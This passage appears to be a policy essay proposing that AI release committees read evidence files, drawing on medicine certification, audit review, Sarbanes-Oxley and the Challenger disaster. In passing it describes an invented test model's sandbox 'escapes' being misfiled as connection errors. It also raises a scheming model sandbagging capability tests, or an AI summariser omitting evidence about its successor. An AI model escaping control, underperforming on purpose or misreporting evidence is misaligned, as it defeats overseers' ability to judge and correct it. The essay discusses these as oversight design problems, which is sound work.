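Under a workable duty, everyone on the approving committee would read the same short file and a share of the full reports, then sign a statement of what they had read. In the example below, this takes each member about seven hours. People who certify medicines, audits and company accounts already have rules about what they must check, but none of those rules requires them to read everything. The evidence that such rules improve results is weak. Reading the file also doesn't help if the warning isn't in it, as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows.

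### Certifying a batch of medicine

In the European Union, a company can't sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person has certified it. This person is responsible for ensuring that the company made and checked the batch according to the law, the product's licence and good manufacturing practice. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) lists what the Qualified Person must personally ensure, and the list is short:

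- The company's manufacturing licence permits the certification.
- The company has met any extra requirements of national law.
- The certification is in the official register.

None of these involves looking at a test result. The Qualified Person is also responsible for 21 other points, including whether the test data meet the specification and whether investigations into the batch have gone far enough, but trained staff or outside firms can do that work. The Qualified Person can rely on the company's quality system if they have "on-going assurance" that this reliance is "well founded". According to the consultancy NSF-DBA, the paper proposing the revision listed the minimum that a Qualified Person must personally do as one of the points EU countries had interpreted differently.

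Before certifying a batch, the Qualified Person should still know about any departure from the approved process that could affect compliance, and about the outcome of any audit with a critical impact on quality. Staff should investigate an unexpected departure thoroughly, correct its root cause and establish that its effect on the batch is negligible.

In the invented Heron example, an engineer closed the network gap and nobody investigated the six escapes further. A connection error in a test with no internet connection is a departure from the plan, even if nobody knows the cause. Under rules like these, the executive should have heard about the six odd runs, whether or not she looked at the other 394.

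But a Qualified Person checks each batch against a specification a regulator has already approved, and the factory has often made the same product many times. A new frontier model has no approved specification, so its approver has less reason to trust routine checks to catch important problems.

### The second reviewer of an audit

Before an American accounting firm issues its audit report on a listed company, a second senior person has to review the work and agree. This rule is *AS 1220*, set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that Congress created to oversee these audits. The reviewer must know enough to lead the audit, and normally can't have led either of the previous two.

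The reviewer evaluates the audit team's most important judgements by talking to the team and going through its documents. These include the financial statements, the draft audit report, records of any consultations on contentious matters, and a document listing all the team's significant findings. The reviewer also has to consider serious risks that the team didn't identify, and judge whether the documents support the team's conclusions. The reviewer doesn't repeat the audit, so they have to trust the team on much of the detailed checking.

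The firm can't let its client use the report until the reviewer approves it. The reviewer can't approve it if they know of a significant deficiency, such as too little evidence. The record must identify the reviewer, the documents they reviewed, and either the date of approval or the reasons for refusing it. None of the AI developers' frameworks requires a record like this. Amendments to the standard take effect on 15 December 2026, but they don't change the record-keeping rule.

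PCAOB (2018) announced the results of a staff study of the standard's effects, the first such study it had done for any of its standards. The summary, *Engagement Quality Review*, reports that reviewers had become involved earlier and that there was some evidence that audits had improved. Reviewers spent more time on each audit, but the increase was very small compared with the total hours. The staff cautioned that the study could not show that the standard had caused the improvement.

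Later inspections were less encouraging. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) reports that the share of inspected firms with at least one deficiency in these reviews rose from 37 per cent in 2020 to 42 per cent in 2022. In 82 per cent of the criticisms from 2021 and 2022, reviewers had failed to notice problems in the audit that inspectors later found. Only 5 per cent involved firms that hadn't done a review.

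These figures suggest that it is easier to make a firm hold a review than to make the reviewer notice what is wrong. They don't show the failure rate for audits in general, because inspectors don't choose audits at random. Workload may be part of the reason reviewers miss problems. In 2023 the PCAOB found that one firm lacked adequate policies to keep its partners' workloads low enough for them to review competently.

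### Executives who certify the accounts

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 comes closest to requiring a chief executive to read something. It requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in every annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed the report (U.S. Code, 2010). According to FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, this means they need to have read and understood the entire filing, and should be able to explain why they believe each statement in it.

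The report is a summary of the company's accounts, and the statute doesn't require either officer to go through the ledgers. They certify that the report is accurate only "based on the officer's knowledge", so an executive who knows very little could sign honestly.

To address this, the statute also makes the officers responsible for how information reaches them. They must design internal controls that bring material information to their attention, evaluate those controls within the 90 days before the report, and publish their conclusions. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud involving managers, however small.

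A similar certificate for an AI release would cover the evidence and how it reached the executive. Heron's executive could truthfully certify that, to her knowledge, the model had scored 38 per cent, but she would find it harder to certify that she had checked how staff decide which runs to leave out of the score.

### The warning that never reached the top

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets.

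NASA had four levels of review for a launch. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, NASA's project managers reviewed the certificates, and the results went to the head of the shuttle programme and then to a senior official at headquarters. The night before the launch, the forecast was well below freezing, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius).

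NASA's project managers challenged this on a conference call. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves, took about half an hour, and then recommended launching, against the views of their engineers. Stanley Reinartz, the NASA manager who had to decide whether to take the matter higher, did not do so. Around midnight he and a colleague spoke to the head of the programme about ice and the ships that would recover the boosters, apparently without mentioning the seals.

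The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later asked four senior officials whether they had known about Thiokol's objections before the launch, and none had. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the people who made the decision would have launched if they had known all the facts.

A duty to read the file wouldn't have told the officials about the problem with the seals, because the readiness papers for the flight came to "several inches of paper" and didn't mention it. After earlier damage to the seals, NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches, which the project manager had waived for six flights in a row. The officials above him didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. His office also hadn't classified the damage as an anomaly, so it never went into the log that the higher levels checked. Heron's escapes went unnoticed in much the same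 way, because someone had filed them under the wrong heading.

Reviews for some earlier flights had mentioned the damage. The first gave figures and expressed limited concern. The later ones said only that it had happened again and wasn't a concern. In its chapter on the history of the problem, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that as the joint problems grew in number and severity, NASA had minimised them in management briefings and reports.

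NASA now has a formal process for dissent. According to the presentation *Dissenting Opinion Process*, staff can write up a disagreement in a memo, which a representative of each side approves before it goes to the next level of management. This is meant to stop managers from describing an opponent's argument badly or not passing it on. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges that the agency has had disasters in which decision-makers never heard technically sound objections, and tells managers to seek out dissent.

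In 2006, NASA's head of safety and its chief engineer both declined to concur with a shuttle launch when they signed the certificate of flight readiness, Spaceflight Now reported. The administrator, Mike Griffin, heard their arguments and launched anyway, so he took the risk knowing who disagreed with him and why. Both men accepted his decision because they saw a threat to the vehicle but not a direct threat to the crew. The shuttle came back safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right.

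### A rule for AI releases

These examples suggest a rule with six parts. It assumes a committee of eight, one of whom is the executive who makes the final decision:

1. All eight read a core file of at most 60 pages.
2. They divide the full reports among themselves, so that every page has two named readers.
3. Any member can open the raw transcripts and incident records directly, without asking the testers to choose some.
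4. They have at least five working days to read, starting when the file is complete.
5. Each member signs a statement listing what they read in full, what they knew only from a summary, and which raw records they opened.
6. Anyone who worked on the tests or safeguards can send all eight members a written dissent. The executive has to answer it in writing before approving the release.

The core file's contents matter more than its length. It should include the main results and a comparison with other models, which was the context missing for the Fable 5 jailbreak. It should also list every run that staff excluded from a score, every requirement they waived and every incident they closed, with the reasons. Managers tend to cut these details from a summary because each one looks minor, so the rule has to require them. Dissents and the testers' account of the limitations should be included unedited.

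For Heron, the core file would have shown all eight members the six excluded runs, and one member might have been curious enough to open a transcript. That is far from certain, but much more likely than with a one-page note.

The rule would have had mixed results in the real cases at OpenAI. In May 2024, the advisory group had little time with GPT-4o's test results, and a fixed reading period would have given it more. In April 2025, the testers who had doubts about the new version of GPT-4o could have described them to the decision-maker in their own words, though that might not have changed the outcome. The rule would not help with a model that never goes to the committee, which Mira Murati said nearly happened in 2023.

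The duty should apply only to decisions that advance a model's development or release. Nobody should have to read 60 pages before pausing a training run or withdrawing a model. The company could also release an urgent security fix first and have the committee read the evidence within a few days. Routine updates would need a shorter process, but any committee member should be able to ask for the full one, because a company in a hurry will be tempted to call a release routine.

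### How many hours would it take?

Suppose the full reports run to 600 pages and each page takes two minutes to read. Each of the eight committee members would need 20 hours to read everything, for a total of 160 hours. An executive who also has a company to run probably won't spend 20 hours on this, and one who tries may start skimming halfway through.

Under the model rule, each of the committee's eight members reads the 60-page core file and 150 pages of the full reports. That is 210 pages, which takes each member seven hours and the whole committee 56. The full reports total 600 pages and the members together read 1,200, so every page still has two readers.

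Having fewer people read each page makes it more likely that everyone misses a problem. If each reader independently has an even chance of noticing a problem on a page, eight readers would all miss it once in 256 times, while two would both miss it once in four. The difference is probably smaller in practice, since colleagues with similar training tend to miss the same things and tired readers miss more. Even so, the pages most likely to contain a problem belong in the core file, which all eight people read.

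Incident records need a different approach, because there may be too many to read. Suppose there are 400, the core file gives a one-line summary of each, and eight of the summaries are wrong. A member picks 40 records at random and compares each with its summary. The chance that the sample misses all eight errors is about 43 per cent (360/400 × 359/399 × ... × 353/393). The member would then find nothing wrong, and the committee might conclude that the summaries were reliable.

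The committee would have to check 124 records to get the chance of missing all eight below 5 per cent. If each member checks 16, the committee covers 128. At ten minutes a record, that adds two hours and 40 minutes of work for each member.

| Plan | Hours per member | Hours for the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads all 600 pages | 20 | 160 |
| Core file and 150 assigned pages | 7 | 56 |
| The same, plus 16 incident records each | about 9.7 | about 77 |

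The last plan takes less than half as long as having everyone read all the reports, and it is the only one that includes any raw records. Finding one wrong summary wouldn't reveal the other seven, but it would give the committee a reason to have staff recheck every record of the same kind.

These figures are assumptions. Dense technical pages could easily take five minutes each, which would raise the total from seven hours to 17.5. A company could find out the actual reading time by timing its own staff.

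### What if an AI writes the summaries?

Developers already use AI to search and review their logs, so having a model write the core file would be a natural next step. A model has no bonus that depends on the launch, and it can review far more of the logs than a manager can.

A model's mistakes may follow a pattern. If it describes one escape as a connection error, it will probably describe the next one the same way. A check can therefore target the kinds of records where mistakes are likely. Suppose the eight wrong summaries are all among 50 records labelled as network or configuration faults. A random check of 20 of those 50 would miss all eight only about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for 40 records picked from the full 400. But the checker has to know which label to suspect, so the committee should check some records of every kind and more of the kinds that could hide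 something serious.

The summariser may also be closely related to the model it is describing. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that a scheming model could undermine every other safety assessment, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A model with hidden aims that summarised the evidence about its successor could undermine the assessment even more simply, by leaving something out. Using another developer's model would reduce this risk, but the company would have to give a competitor's system access to its most sensitive records.

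Even an honest summary, by a person or a model, can make the evidence look tidier than it is. Ziosi and colleagues point out that reducing a risk to a single score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. They found little specific guidance on how to present estimates of frontier AI risk so that people can use them without settling too early on a simplified number. A model told to be brief and clear may make this worse by leaving out doubts to save space.

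These problems don't justify banning AI summaries, since human managers also write bad ones, as the manager in the Heron example did. If a model wrote part of the core file, the file should identify that part and link each claim to its source passage. A named employee should be responsible for its accuracy, and members should always read the dissents and limitations in the original. Australian courts require a minister's briefing to be accurate and cover the essential content, and the same standard would work for a model's summary.

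### Objections to the rule

Many executives couldn't follow a report on virology, and making them read one might only give them false confidence. The PCAOB's answer is to choose reviewers who could have led the work. An AI developer could likewise give the biology report to a biologist on the committee, who would write a note for the others on anything the core file leaves out. The executive would still learn where the experts disagree, which they couldn't learn from a recommendation alone. But the objection is partly right, because a good specialist's reading of most technical pages is worth more than the chief executive's. The rule therefore has the executive read everything in the core file but only a share of the rest.

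Companies will also worry about delay, because five working days is a long time when a competitor is about to launch. A model that needs four approvals would take 28 hours of each member's time if every file were full length, though later files could be much shorter if they covered only what had changed. The PCAOB's study suggests that review adds little to the total work. Even a short delay can be expensive, so a company that adopted the rule alone would have a reason to abandon it when competitors were close behind, but this is a better argument for applying the rule to every developer than for having no rule.

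The objection with the most evidence behind it is that a duty to read could become box-ticking. An Australian immigration minister signed a statement that he had considered documents he hadn't read. In 2023 the PCAOB found that a reviewer had approved several audit reports without properly evaluating the teams' work. Signed statements would be more reliable if an internal auditor compared them with the logs of who had opened which file, and asked a few members what they had learned. These checks would catch people who hadn't read the papers, but not the more common failure in the PCAOB's figures, where someone carries out the review and misses the problem. Somebody has to redo part of the review later to find those cases, as the PCAOB's inspectors do.

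Requiring eight people to sign could also make each feel less responsible than a single signer would. Before the Challenger accident, each level of NASA's review relied on certificates from the level below, and the official at the top had a complete set of signatures. In medicine manufacturing, one Qualified Person certifies each finished batch, and if several share the work, they must agree in writing who is responsible for what. The model rule borrows both ideas by requiring two named readers for each page and having one executive make the decision.

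Readers may still need more power than the rule gives them. An audit reviewer can stop a report from going out, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. Giving all eight members a veto could make releases very slow. A narrower option is to let the two readers of a report hold up the decision if they agree that the core file misrepresents the report. The executive could still accept a risk that the readers wouldn't, but not on the basis of a description the readers knew was wrong.

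### A board for internal deployment

Committees usually form for public launches, but staff may use a powerful model for months beforehand. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that decisions about this internal use determine which systems later reach the public, and when. It also describes a circular problem for regulators, who need to know what a company is running internally to oversee it, but can get that information only through oversight.

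Companies' own boards don't fill the gap. Stelling and colleagues found a board-level risk committee at only three of the twelve companies they examined, and concluded that in most cases the chief executive still had a lot of discretion over whether to go ahead.

Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, propose two new bodies. An Internal Deployment Team of company staff would test a model, add safeguards and write a report and a system card. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether staff could use the model, and if so, who and for what. The board could consist of independent experts or, for the most dangerous models, government officials. It could ask for more tests, more data or outside advice, and would keep checking how staff used the model after approving it.

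This board would be more independent than OpenAI's advisory group, and it would make the final decision. Other industries have comparable controls. In the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the aviation regulator before test-flying a new aircraft, and a research reactor needs a licence even if it never sells electricity. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an outside board may achieve little if the company can overrule or disband it.

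The board would depend heavily on the team's report, though, because the proposal requires the team to brief the board in detail but doesn't require members to read any transcripts before they decide. A board entirely of outsiders might depend on the report even more than a committee of colleagues, who at least hear things informally. The model rule would apply to this board with few changes, because the proposal already includes usage logs and audit trails that members could search themselves.

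Stix and colleagues also build their proposals around "tripwires", conditions that must be met before a company has to act. This keeps the burden low, since developers produce many versions of a model and a board couldn't study them all. But Heron scored below its threshold, so the board might never have had a reason to look at it. The company could reduce this risk by sending the board a few randomly chosen below-threshold models each year, along with their transcripts.
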